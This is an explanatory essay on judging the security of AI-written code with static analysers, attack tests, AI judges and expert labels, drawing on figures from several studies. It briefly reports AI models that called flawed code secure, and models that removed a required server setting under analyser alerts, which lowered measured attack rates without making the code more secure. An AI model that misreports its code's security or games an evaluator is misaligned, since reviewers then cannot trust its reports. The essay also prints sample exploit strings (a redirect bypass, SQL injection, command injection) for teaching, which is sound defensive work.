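# Expert labels as the reference for judging the security of AI-written code, and the problem of checking the evaluator

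## Why software security has no complete ground truth

Large language models write a growing share of the world's software, and they often write code that attackers can exploit to steal data, take over a machine, or redirect users to sites they didn't mean to visit. It is hard to say how often this happens, partly because studies differ so much in their questions, methods and metrics that many of their results can't be directly compared, as Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) found in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*. A more basic difficulty is that before anyone can report that, say, 40% of a model's programs are insecure, a person or a tool has to decide whether each program is secure.

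Anything that issues such a verdict is an evaluator, and researchers use four kinds. A static analyser, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, is a program that looks for weaknesses in source code without running it. An attack test runs the program, sends it hostile input and records whether the program breaks a security rule. An AI judge is a language model instructed to decide whether code is secure. The fourth kind is a person with security training who reads the code. According to *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (2026), human review is laborious and needs its own reliability checks, an AI judge may hallucinate, and a tool adds its own bias to the result.

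None of the four has an answer key. The ground truth about a program is its actual security status, not anyone's verdict on it. Nobody has a complete record of that status, and hiring more reviewers would not produce one.

### A redirect with a hole in it

Suppose a website calls the following function after a visitor logs in. The function takes an address and returns the one the visitor's browser should open next. If the address it receives is outside example.com, it should return the home page.

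```python
import re

def redirect_target(url):
    if re.match(r"https://example\.com", url):
        return url
    return "/"
```

The check tests only how the address begins. The address `https://example.com@evil.com` passes, but a browser treats `example.com` as a user name and connects to evil.com. An attacker can therefore send out a link to the real site containing this address. After login, the site redirects the victim to evil.com, which could show a copy of the real login page. Security specialists call this flaw an open redirect.

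*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) describes a function of this sort that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote after criticising and revising its own draft. The function restricted redirects to example.com, but an address like the one above might still get through. The model often presented this code as secure, and the static analysers reported no risk. When the researchers mentioned open redirects, the model found the vulnerability and fixed it.

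The natural repair is to parse the address and require the host name to be exactly example.com, but this doesn't settle whether the function is secure. If the site is a link shortener, it needs to send visitors to any address, so the check is a bug. If example.com lets its users publish pages, an attacker can put a fake login form on one of them, and the check will allow it. Python's standard parser also reads the host in `https://evil.com\@example.com` as example.com, while browsers treat the backslash as a slash and go to evil.com. Whether that matters depends on whether the web framework re-encodes the address before a browser sees it, which these few lines don't show.

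### Secure for what, and against whom

"Secure" has a definite meaning only relative to a specification and a threat model. A specification defines what a program must do and must never do. A threat model defines who might attack the program, what that attacker can reach, and which harms count. Programmers rarely write either one down in full. Someone who asks a coding model for "a function that redirects after login" has provided almost none of this information.

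Even when a specification is explicit, an evaluator can flag code for following it. BaxBench, a benchmark of small web applications, requires each server to listen on 0.0.0.0, meaning all of its network interfaces, because the tests cannot reach it otherwise. A Semgrep rule flags this setting as a weakness. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) passed such alerts to models while they were writing code and told them to put the task first. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. This made their applications unreachable, so both the functional tests and the attacks failed. The measured rate of successful attacks therefore fell, although the code was no more secure.

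Researchers usually narrow the question, but in different ways. The reviewers who worked with Firouzi and Ghafari checked each program only for the weakness its task was meant to provoke, drawn from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weakness types. A program they marked secure could still contain any of the others. On one of their benchmarks, Lunghi and colleagues counted a program as secure if it had no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. If the redirect function appeared in a program written for a database query task, the program could count as secure under the first definition but should count as insecure under the second, even if no one made a mistake. The CWE also lists weaknesses rather than vulnerabilities. As Ji and colleagues note, a weakness can lead to a vulnerability if an attacker discovers and exploits it.

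Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security*, conclude from this that security is more than the absence of analyser warnings, and that a study's checks must match the threat model the study claims. This rule is useful for reading papers, but it doesn't supply the missing threat models.

### What no algorithm can decide

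Even with a complete written specification and threat model, a mathematical limit remains. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on checking what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have a particular behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. "Never sends a visitor outside example.com" is a property of this kind.

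No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it contains an open redirect. For any program P, we can write a redirect function that runs P and then sends the visitor to evil.com. This function is insecure exactly when P finishes, because if P runs forever, the function never redirects the visitor. A perfect checker for open redirects could therefore determine, for every P, whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

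The theorem rules out only an algorithm that is fully automatic, always gives an answer and is right about every program. Much is still possible if any of those requirements is relaxed. An analyser may over-approximate, flagging every program that might break the rule, so that it misses no bad programs but raises false alarms on good ones. Møller and Schwartzbach, in their Aarhus University course notes *Static Program Analysis*, point out that an analyser with the right approximations can check all possible executions of a program and give guarantees about them, whereas testing can reveal errors but cannot show their absence. People can also prove things about one particular program, or write in a restricted language that makes proofs easier.

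Rice's theorem rules out a perfect analyser, but it does not explain why today's tools miss as much as they do. The analysers missed the redirect, yet nothing in the theorem prevents a tool from catching a flaw in a function this short if someone writes a rule for it. The theorem is also no reason to prefer human reviewers, since nobody knows a method by which a person could judge every program correctly.

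### Evidence that runs one way

Attacks on a released program can show that it is insecure, but surviving them can't show that it is secure, as Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid bad outcomes. A single break-in proves that a system is outside Y, but no observation proves that a system is in Y, because a bad outcome could still happen later. Herley mentions that he had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years don't establish that the password is secure or refute the claim that it is insecure.

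The same is true of the redirect. A single address, `https://example.com@evil.com`, is enough to show that the original version is vulnerable. If a tester tries a thousand addresses on the repaired version and none gets through, the tester knows only that those thousand are blocked. The one with the backslash may still get through.

One option is to replace "secure" with a list of goals that people can check, such as "the host name must equal example.com". But Herley argues that an attacker can use something the list doesn't cover, such as the backslash address, so a program that meets every goal can still suffer a bad outcome. A formal proof has a related limit because it applies to a mathematical model of the system. Herley and van Oorschot stress in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that only observation can show how well such a model fits the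 real system.

If a reviewer marks a program secure in an answer key and somebody later breaks it, the label has to change. But if the reviewer marks a program insecure without demonstrating an attack, no number of failed attacks can prove that label wrong. That would take an argument from the code itself, under stated assumptions about the attacker.

### Scoring a verdict against a reference

Because ground truth is out of reach for most programs, researchers instead use a reference label, a verdict they treat as correct when scoring another evaluator. Reference labels can come from several sources. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) lists synthetic tasks, public vulnerability collections and the histories of open-source projects as the sources existing benchmarks use. An expert label is a reference label given by a person with security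 training who has examined the code.

Scoring against reference labels is arithmetic. In an invented example, a static analyser examines 100 programs, 40 of which have the reference label "insecure".

| | Reference: insecure | Reference: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser flags it | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Analyser passes it | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Recall is the share of insecure programs that the analyser flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, here 24 of 36, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of secure programs that the analyser flags, here 12 of 60, or 20%. The base rate is the share of programs in the sample that are insecure, here 40%.

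Similar totals can hide many wrong verdicts. The analyser flags 36 programs and the reference marks 40 as insecure, yet 28 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. Precision also means little without the base rate. If only 5 of the 100 programs were insecure, the same analyser would flag 3 of them along with 19 secure ones, and its precision would drop to 14%. Lunghi and colleagues report one case in which 38.6% of the working applications that Semgrep or Bandit flagged were exploitable, against 41.0% of all working applications, so a flag did not help predict whether an attack would succeed.

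These figures assume that the labels in the table's columns are correct. Suppose that 6 of the 12 "false alarms" were real flaws that the labeller overlooked. The analyser's true precision is then 83%, its recall 65% and its false-alarm rate 11%, all better than the table shows. The opposite error is worse because it is hidden: when the analyser and the labeller have the same blind spots, they agree that insecure programs are secure. If 10 of the 48 programs that both passed are in fact insecure, true recall is 24 of 50, or 48%, and this can't be detected from the table.

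### Checking the evaluator

The reference also needs checking against something better, whose own reliability is in question. This need to check each evaluator against another uncertain one can be called evaluation recursion, which is a description rather than an established term. In work on AI-written code, the chain usually runs as follows: a model writes programs, an automatic evaluator judges them, experts label a sample to score the automatic evaluator, and a second expert repeats some of the labels to check the first.

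Lunghi and colleagues measured how much circular evaluation would have changed their results. Evaluation is circular when a system is scored with the evaluator that guided or selected its output, or with a close relative of that evaluator. One of their benchmarks, RiskyPy, consists of 73 tasks that its makers kept only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution. Several of the methods they compared used the same two analysers to guide the model, so scoring the output with them would have been circular. When the analysers were used for scoring, guidance significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. When an AI judge was used instead, the gain in working, secure programs was significant in 2 of the 12.

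To check the AI judge, the team asked two software engineering experts, with eight and seven years of experience, to label the same 50 programs under the definition the judge had received. The two agreed on 33. If every program has one right answer, one of them was wrong about each of the other 17, so their 100 labels contain at least 17 errors. One expert called 30 programs secure and the other called 17 secure, and the first was more lenient in 15 of the 17 disputes. This looks less like carelessness than a difference in threat models, which is also where the trouble with the redirect began.

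Software testers face a similar difficulty, called the test oracle problem. An oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output on a test is right, and much software has no dependable one. Lin and colleagues list weak oracles as a recurring fault in research on AI-written code. Programs that pass a limited set of tests may fail additional ones, and model-generated tests may reproduce what the code does instead of checking what it should do. For example, a test that a model derived from the redirect function could expect `https://example.com@evil.com` to come back unchanged, and it would pass every time. Oracles are harder to build for security because a security rule has to hold for every input an attacker might think of, while an ordinary test needs the right answer for only one input.

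Using AI judges risks circular evaluation because a judge may be related to the models it grades. *TOSSS* (2026), a benchmark of models' security skills, objects to any use of AI judges because the security reliability of language models is what is being tested. The objection is fair as a default, but researchers can test how much it matters. The evaluator in *DualGauge* (2025) belonged to the same family as several of the models it graded, so the researchers checked for favouritism. Its false-accept rate was roughly 10% on code from its own family and roughly 20% on code from others, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. The researchers could calculate these rates because people had already labelled the cases.

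That dependence on people is the best argument for a claim made in much of this literature, that expert labelling is the remaining control when automatic evaluators cannot be used to validate their own results. Firouzi and Ghafari take a strong version of this position, concluding that human intervention is necessary to ensure code security, though they concede that human bias may affect their own labels. For the claim to hold, experts have to err less often than the tools do, or at least in different places, and someone has to be able to show this without relying on the same tools. A successful attack can also show that code is vulnerable without an expert label. When a browser lands on evil.com, the redirect is open, and no expert needs to certify it. Expert labels therefore matter most for programs that no attack has yet broken, where experts have no decisive observation to rely on.

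## Running static analysers and measuring what they miss

Researchers usually judge the security of AI-written code with static analysers. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed work that leading software engineering venues published in 2025 and listed nine studies of secure code generation. Eight used an analyser to evaluate the code, and four included no manual inspection of the output. Newer work still relies on these tools. *SEEK* (2026), a system that retrieves security knowledge for a model, takes its security scores from CodeQL on one benchmark and from rules for Semgrep and a similar tool, Weggli, on another.

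### From a line of code to an alert

The following function lets customers search the notes on their own invoices. It is adapted from an example in *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026).

```python
@app.get("/invoices/search")
@login_required
def search_invoices():
    q = request.args["q"]
    mine = current_user.account_id
    sql = (f"SELECT memo FROM invoices "
           f"WHERE account_id = {mine} AND memo LIKE '%{q}%'")
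    return [row[0] for row in db.execute(sql)]
```

The variable `q` holds whatever the customer typed, and the function pastes it into a database command. Someone who searches for `' UNION SELECT password FROM users --` closes the quotation early and adds another command, so the page lists passwords along with the notes. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the CWE catalogue.

Bandit looks for such flaws by matching patterns. It parses the file into a syntax tree, in which the function is one node, its statements are nodes below it, and `db.execute(sql)` is a call with one argument. It then runs a set of checks, each of which looks for a particular pattern in the tree. Semgrep works similarly, with rules in a notation that resembles the source code. When part of the program matches a rule, the tool reports the line, the rule and usually a CWE number. When nothing matches, it reports nothing,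 and a study that relies on the tool counts the program as secure.

The quality of the verdict depends on how the rule is written. A rule that looks for a call to `execute` with a formatted string directly inside the brackets would miss this function, which builds the string in one statement and uses it in the next. A broader rule that flags every formatted string beginning with SELECT would catch the flaw, but it would also flag a harmless program that inserts a fixed table name no customer can influence.

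CodeQL can avoid both mistakes because it tracks where data goes. It stores facts about the program in a relational database, such as which expression feeds which variable and which function calls which. A rule for taint analysis then lists sources, where an outsider's data enters the program, and sinks, where that data could do harm. For the search function, the analysis goes like this:

1. `request.args["q"]` is a source, so `q` carries the outsider's data.
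2. The formatted string contains `q`, so `sql` carries it too.
3. `db.execute` is a sink, and `sql` is the command it runs.
4. An unbroken path leads from source to sink, so CodeQL raises an alert.

If a helper function in the same program built the string, CodeQL could follow `q` into the helper and back out. The usual repair sends the customer's text separately from the command:

```python
db.execute("SELECT memo FROM invoices WHERE account_id = ? AND memo LIKE ?",
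           [mine, f"%{q}%"])
```

The text still reaches the database, but only as a value to search for, so it can't change the command. With no path to the sink, a well-written taint rule raises no alert.

Taint analysis misses a flaw if the source or sink is missing from its lists. A rule also needs a list of operations that make data safe, and a wrong entry there can hide flaws too. For example, a rule that accepted any regular-expression check as sufficient would pass the redirect function that lets visitors through to evil.com. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of FlowDroid, a taint analyser for Android apps, which raises false alarms and misses flaws because its lists are fixed regardless of what an app is for. Semgrep also accepts taint rules, so a study's results depend on the enabled rules as well as the tool.

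### A flaw with nothing to match

A second function in the same application returns one invoice by its number.

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return Invoice.query.filter(Invoice.id == invoice_id).first()
```

Any logged-in customer can change the number in the URL and read somebody else's invoice, because this function doesn't restrict its results to the customer's account as the search function did. Adding the condition `Invoice.account_id == current_user.account_id` fixes this.

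The flaw is a missing comparison, which neither pattern matching nor taint analysis detects. Pattern matching fails because the code has no suspicious shape, and the same lines would be correct in an application where all users share their invoices. Taint analysis fails because the number travels from the request to the database only as a value, so it can't alter the command. Duarte and colleagues describe the missing piece as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds when user u may act on resource r. Each application defines that relation for itself, so nobody can write a general rule for it in advance.

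Analysers have some authorisation rules, but according to Duarte and colleagues these check for a conventional guard, such as `@login_required`, which this function has. A rule could instead flag every lookup by number, but most of the alerts might be false, because a lookup is a flaw only if no other code limits customers to their own records. Checking this requires reading the rest of the application. The applications that Duarte and colleagues studied had a median of 220 routes (addresses that trigger a piece of code).

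One benchmark contains 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws from 25 open-source applications. CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them. The researchers' own system, which sends AI agents through an application one route at a time, found 19. The researchers had chosen a class of flaw that static analysers handle badly, so these results don't show how well the tools detect other flaws. CodeQL did better than the agents on a standard set of injection flaws in Java.

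Still, access control is a major omission. In November 2025, an access-control flaw in OpenReview, a peer-review platform used by many machine-learning conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers behind more than 10,000 submissions.

### Two tools against human labels

Firouzi and Ghafari measured how often the static analysers disagree with people. They used 1,080 Python programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, ten per task. Trained reviewers checked each program for the weakness its task was meant to provoke and labelled 39% of the programs insecure. Firouzi and Ghafari then scored the tools against these labels.

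| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Semgrep | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Both flag the program | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The approximate counts for CodeQL's row can be calculated from the percentages. An insecure rate of 39% would mean about 421 insecure programs and 659 secure ones. CodeQL passed 80% of all programs, so it flagged about 216. With a precision of 0.67, about 145 of those flags were correct.

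| | Label: insecure | Label: secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 145 | 71 | 216 |
| CodeQL passes it | 276 | 588 | 864 |
| Total | 421 | 659 | 1,080 |

CodeQL missed 276 of the 421 insecure programs, or nearly two in three. Of the 864 programs it passed, 32% were insecure, compared with 39% of all the programs. A pass from CodeQL was therefore weak evidence that a program was secure.

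The same reconstruction gives about 195 missed flaws and 206 false alarms, so around 400 of Semgrep's 1,080 verdicts were wrong. Semgrep looks much better if one compares only the totals, because the two kinds of error almost cancel out. It passed 60% of the programs, and the reviewers passed 61%.

An evaluator that answered "secure" every time would have agreed with 61% of the labels. In the rebuilt table, CodeQL agrees with 733 labels, or 68%, and Semgrep with about 63%. The paper's text gives 61% for CodeQL and 65% for Semgrep, and rounding can't explain the difference. If CodeQL flagged 216 programs and agreed with only 61% of the labels, its recall would be about 0.26 and its precision 0.50. The stated percentages also put Semgrep ahead, while the published recall and precision put CodeQL ahead. Perhaps the percentages count something narrower, such as whether a tool named the right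 weakness.

On either set of figures, neither tool beats the constant answer by more than about seven points. Agreement is a crude measure, though, since CodeQL found 145 flaws and the constant answer finds none.

Accepting a flag from either tool would have caught about 245 of the 421 insecure programs (58%), with about 237 false alarms. Adding CodeQL to Semgrep would have helped only a little, because Semgrep also flagged about 126 of the 145 insecure programs that CodeQL caught.

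Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels, because both tools often reported weaknesses other than the one the reviewers were looking for, and nobody checked those reports. If those reports counted as flags, some of the 71 "false alarms" may have been real flaws of another kind, and some of the 145 correct flags may have been right by accident. The figures are also less certain than they would be for 1,080 unrelated programs, because a rule that fails on one solution to a task may well fail on the other nine.

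CodeQL did worse in a second comparison. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested it on CyberNative, a labelled dataset of AI-generated programs. CodeQL flagged 150 of 400 insecure programs and 148 of 400 secure ones, so its flags were almost unrelated to the labels. A rule-based detector from another benchmark got 61% of its verdicts right. CyberNative's labels are probably less reliable than those of trained reviewers, so this result deserves less weight than Firouzi and Ghafari's.

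### Why recall can be 4% or 94%

Lunghi and colleagues audited Bandit and Semgrep on three benchmarks, using programs that three models had written without help from any analyser. They considered only programs that worked, and counted a program as flagged if either tool raised an alert. They took the reference label from each benchmark's own security check: tests with hostile input in SecEvalPlus, attacks on a running server in BaxBench, and an AI judge in RiskyPy.

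The next table gives the results for the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The counts combine three runs of each task and were calculated from the published percentages.

| | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 9 of 215 (4%) | 3 of 132 (2%) | 75.0% | 62.0% |
| BaxBench | 22 of 68 (32%) | 35 of 98 (36%) | 38.6% | 41.0% |
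| RiskyPy | 90 of 96 (94%) | 99 of 115 (86%) | 47.6% | 45.5% |

The contrast is similar for the other two models. On SecEvalPlus, 62% to 87% of working programs failed at least one security test, and the analysers flagged only 4% to 6% of the failing programs. On RiskyPy, the analysers' recall was 80% to 94%, but their precision was 48% to 61%, barely above each model's base rate.

High recall on RiskyPy is therefore less impressive than it looks, because the analysers flagged 90% of the working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for it. A tool that flagged 90% of programs at random would also catch about 90% of the insecure ones.

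Treating every program without alerts as secure would overstate this model's security by 58 percentage points on SecEvalPlus and understate it by 44 on RiskyPy, even with the same two tools and settings. On SecEvalPlus, this method would rate almost 97% of working programs as secure, although only 38% passed the security tests. On RiskyPy, the same method would give 10%, although the judge accepted 55%.

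Much of this contrast comes from how researchers built the benchmarks. For *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write tasks that combined up to three risky activities, such as running system commands or reading files. They removed tasks as too hard if a small model couldn't produce a working solution. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a solution to each remaining task, and Bandit and Semgrep scanned it. If neither raised an alert, a model reworded the task to encourage riskier code. The researchers dropped the task if there was still no alert after three rewordings.

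This procedure selects tasks that lead to alerts, whether or not the code is insecure. Other models tend to write similar code for the same tasks and trigger the same alerts, which raises the flag rate for both secure and insecure programs. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may be biased toward what the two analysers detect. In the 101 tasks they describe, four weaknesses account for 61% of the findings: command injection, poor input validation, SQL injection and unsafe deserialisation (turning untrusted data back into program objects). Missing authorisation never appears among the findings, although authentication and authorisation was one of the 12 activities they started from.

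The tasks in SecEvalPlus were selected without an analyser. In *Toward Secure Code Generation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) explain that software engineering students wrote ten tasks for each of 14 types of weakness. For each task, they also wrote a secure solution that passed all the tests and an insecure one that failed at least one security test. Many of the weaknesses have no pattern in the program text that a rule could match.

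The tests are strict, which may account for some of the "misses". One task is to write a function that lists the files in a folder. The insecure solution inserts the folder's name into a system command, so an attacker can add `; rm MyImportantFile.txt` and delete a file. A model could avoid this problem by writing `return os.listdir(directory)`, which runs no system command. But the tests require one kind of error when the input is `None` and another when it is an empty string. Python's `os.listdir` lists the current folder for `None` and raises a different error from the required one for the empty string, so this solution fails the tests.

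Wang and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that a program should explicitly reject bad input. That is sensible practice, but failing to do it isn't always a vulnerability. If the benchmark counts such failures as insecure, as its description suggests, an analyser that passes the program may not have missed anything an attacker could use.

On BaxBench the most frequent alert concerns the network setting that the tasks require, so it's unsurprising that flags there don't track successful attacks.

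In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python programs from three security datasets and kept the 654 that drew no alert. An AI agent suspected flaws in 235 of these, and another agent tried to exploit them, confirming or partly confirming an exploitable flaw in 95, or 14.5% of the 654. The corresponding figure for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on SecEvalPlus is 61%. The two figures come from different programs and use different standards of proof. Pourleyli and colleagues required evidence of an exploit, while one failed test was enough on SecEvalPlus. The 14.5% figure could also be too low, because the agents may have overlooked flaws, or too high, because an AI agent decided which exploits had succeeded.

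Their agents often confirmed predictable random numbers and weak password hashing, among other flaws. Both usually appear in a single library call, so rule writers could probably add rules to catch them. The missing ownership check in `get_invoice` is a different problem, because no general rule contains the application's policy.

### What an alert count can support

For some purposes, an analyser is the best evaluator available. With a fixed version and fixed rules, it gives the same result on the same program every time, which can't be guaranteed with a human reviewer or an AI judge. It can also check code far more often than a person could. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after nearly every line a model wrote. Analysers suit flaws that can be described as a short local pattern, such as calling `eval` on outside input, loading untrusted `pickle` data or using an XML parser with unsafe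 defaults. A company that wants to keep `eval` out of its code needs little more than the alert.

When a result rests on an analyser, its wording should make that clear. If Semgrep flagged 12% of the programs, a paper should report that rather than "12% of the programs were insecure", which the alerts can't support alone. The analyser's settings also affect what a result means. Pourleyli and colleagues let Semgrep choose its rules automatically and counted every finding from Bandit and Semgrep. Lunghi and colleagues froze a set of 225 Semgrep rules and ignored Bandit alerts below medium severity or confidence, so "clean under Bandit and Semgrep" would mean different things in the two studies. Lin and colleagues propose a reporting checklist in which authors disclose the security check, the threat model and any decisions people made by hand.

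Readers also need to know how many of the programs work. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program which returns a constant, or leaves out the operation the user asked for, may never reach a vulnerable sink, and so would get a perfect security score despite being useless. The paper defines a secure program as one that passes all its security tests, and warns against comparing its numbers directly with those of an earlier study that measured security by the absence of analyser warnings.

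A study can go further if people label a random sample of its programs, including ones the analyser passed. Let b be the base rate, r the analyser's recall and f its false-alarm rate. The share of programs that the analyser flags, p, consists of correct flags and false alarms:

p = r × b + f × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (p − f) / (r − f)

The formula uses r and f, which come from the labels, to turn a flag rate into an estimate of the base rate, the share of programs that are insecure. For CodeQL in Firouzi and Ghafari's data, r is 0.344 and f is 0.108, so a flag rate of 20% gives a base rate of 39%. This necessarily matches the base rate in the labels, because r and f were calculated from the same labels.

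Suppose a newer model writes solutions to the same tasks and CodeQL flags only 12% of them. If r and f haven't changed, about 5% of the new programs are insecure, a large improvement. But the new model might make subtler mistakes that CodeQL detects less often. If recall fell to 0.14, about 38% of the programs would be insecure at the same flag rate, almost as many as before. We therefore can't tell from the flag rate alone whether the new model's code is much more secure.

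When r and f are equal, the formula divides by zero. Insecure and secure programs then trigger alerts equally often, so no correction can recover the base rate from the alerts. CodeQL came very close to this on CyberNative, with a recall of 0.375 and a false-alarm rate of 0.37. Recall for a single model ranged from 4% to 94% in the audit by Lunghi and colleagues, so a study cannot safely take r and f from elsewhere and has to label some of its own programs to estimate them.

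## Testing security by running attacks on the code

An attack test runs the code and tries to cause the kind of failure that a static analyser can only predict. If such tests could always show whether code is secure, researchers would need experts only to write them. Attack testing is therefore the strongest challenge to the claim that expert labels are the one remaining way to check the evaluator.

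### An attack on the invoice page

The function `get_invoice`, which defeated both pattern matching and taint analysis, let any logged-in customer read anyone's invoice. A short test can expose this:

```python
def test_invoice_privacy(server):
    alice, bob = server.new_customer(), server.new_customer()
    memo = random_text()
    number = alice.create_invoice(memo)

    assert memo in alice.read(f"/invoices/{number}")
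    assert memo not in bob.read(f"/invoices/{number}")
```

The test goes like this:

1. A test program builds the application and starts it in an isolated environment.
2. Alice opens her own invoice, which confirms that the page works.
3. Bob, logged in to his own account, requests the same invoice number. This is the hostile input.
4. The test searches Bob's reply for Alice's memo. The memo is random text, so if it turns up there, it came from her invoice.

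Without step 2, an application that crashed on startup would pass, because Bob wouldn't get an invoice from it either. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) also confirms that a request reaches the relevant code before sending a hostile one.

Step 4 checks the result and doesn't require a particular method. A repaired application would pass if it refused Bob's request, reported that the invoice doesn't exist or returned an empty page. *SPLASH* (2026) gives an example from password storage, where sites keep a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. Its test requires two hashes of the same password to differ, whichever library the programmer used.

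The invoice test succeeds where the analysers failed because its author supplied the policy they lacked, that Bob may not read Alice's invoices. Running the program shows what it did, but a person still has to decide whether that was allowed.

### One function or a whole server

*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests single functions, using 119 tasks in five programming languages that cover 31 types of weakness. One task closely resembles the redirect function that let visitors through to evil.com. CodeQL's rule for incomplete address checks looks for Python's `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. The paper shows two insecure functions that escape this rule through small changes in how they are written, and a secure one that triggers it. An attack test avoids this problem by calling the function with an address such as `https://example.com@evil.com` and checking what it returns.

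Some flaws don't show in the returned value, so CWEval's tests also check for other effects. A time limit catches code that an attacker could tie up indefinitely. For C programs, a memory checker reports any access outside the permitted area. The tests detect SQL injection by checking whether the stored data is still intact.

Each task also comes with a secure solution and at least one insecure solution. Both kinds must pass the functional tests, but only the secure one may pass the security tests. This excludes security tests that every solution passes or every solution fails, but a test could still miss a subtler flaw. For example, if a test tried only `https://evil.com`, a function with no check would fail and a properly repaired one would pass, but so would the flawed redirect function.

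*BaxBench* (2025) attacks a running server instead. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 application descriptions with each of 14 web frameworks. For an online calculator, a functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2` and checks that the answer is 5. One attack sends `print(PWND)` to check whether the server runs a visitor's text as code. Another sends `10**10**10`, a number with ten billion digits that could exhaust a server trying to compute it.

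The attacks go through the application's web addresses, so the same script works whatever language or framework the model used. The tests can also inspect the server's files, database and resource use.

Testing the whole server can answer questions that testing a function does not. For example, whether the backslash address `https://evil.com\@example.com` is dangerous depends partly on how the web framework re-encodes it. Testers who run only the function get just the text it returns, but if they run the server, they can check the address that the framework sends to the browser.

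Both designs take a lot of human work. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that security experts wrote BaxBench's attacks by hand, which took about three hours per application description. The paper's own system uses a language model to write the attacks. The system accepts an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of the application and fails against a patched one. This check is partly circular because the same model creates the second version and judges the results. People still spend about 15 minutes verifying each application's tests.

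### Judging a run instead of a program

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that needs no ready-made tests for each task. A language model reads the task and the code and proposes probes, which are short scripts that call the program with hostile input. Its instructions forbid it to output the expected correct result or a verdict on whether the code is secure. FALCON runs each probe and records a trace of the input, the returned value, any errors, side effects and the functions that ran. A separate verifier then judges the trace.

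A probe can cause the violation it is meant to detect. Suppose a probe tests whether a download function leaks a secret file. If the probe opens the file and prints it, the secret appears in the trace even though the function didn't leak it. A probe might also replace the function it is supposed to attack with its own version. FALCON uses 12 rules to reject such probes. It applies some before the script runs and uses the others to check in the trace that the program under test caused the event. The rules rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes in one set of experiments. If no probe passes, FALCON reports "no evidence" rather than "secure".

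The verifier first checks for crashes caused by memory errors, then applies 21 fixed detectors. For instance, the open-redirect detector fires when the program returns an address that leads to a host chosen by the probe and not permitted by the task. An AI judge reads the trace only if these steps do not settle the case, and it has no access to the program's source code.

Le and colleagues compared these methods on inputs from CWEval, using the benchmark's tests to supply the reference labels.

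| | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 judging source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judging traces | 99.8% | 23.9% | 88.0% |
| Crash check and detectors only | 97.4% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| Full verifier with GPT-5.2 | 99.8% | 2.7% | 98.6% |

Judging a trace is a much narrower task than judging source code. To assess the redirect function from its source, a model has to consider every address an attacker might send and work out what the code would do with each. The trace shows that the function received `https://example.com@evil.com` and returned it unchanged, so the model only has to recognise that this address leads to evil.com.

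However, the inputs came from CWEval, whose makers had already worked out which attacks were relevant. The 88% therefore measures how well GPT-5.2 recognises violations it is shown, not how well FALCON finds them. GPT-5.2 also wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the secure runs. The hand-designed detectors were more accurate than the AI judge, so much of the verifier's reliability comes from the people who translated CWE entries into observable events.

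### The wrong crash

A program can crash for many reasons, so a crash alone doesn't prove that an attack triggered the intended flaw. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to trigger 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. An agent should get credit only for triggering the flaw it was told to look for. People wrote most of this software, but the same grading problem affects tests of AI-written code.

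Under a simple rule, any crash counts as a success, while a stricter rule requires the attack to crash the vulnerable version and run cleanly on the patched one. Lee and colleagues instead used an AI judge to compare the results from the vulnerable version, the patched version and the latest release with a description of the intended flaw. They then determined the correct answers by hand and found that 464 attempts, across six combinations of agent and model, had triggered the intended flaw.

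| | Attempts credited | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| Crash before the patch, clean run after | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| AI judge | 455 | 4 | 13 |

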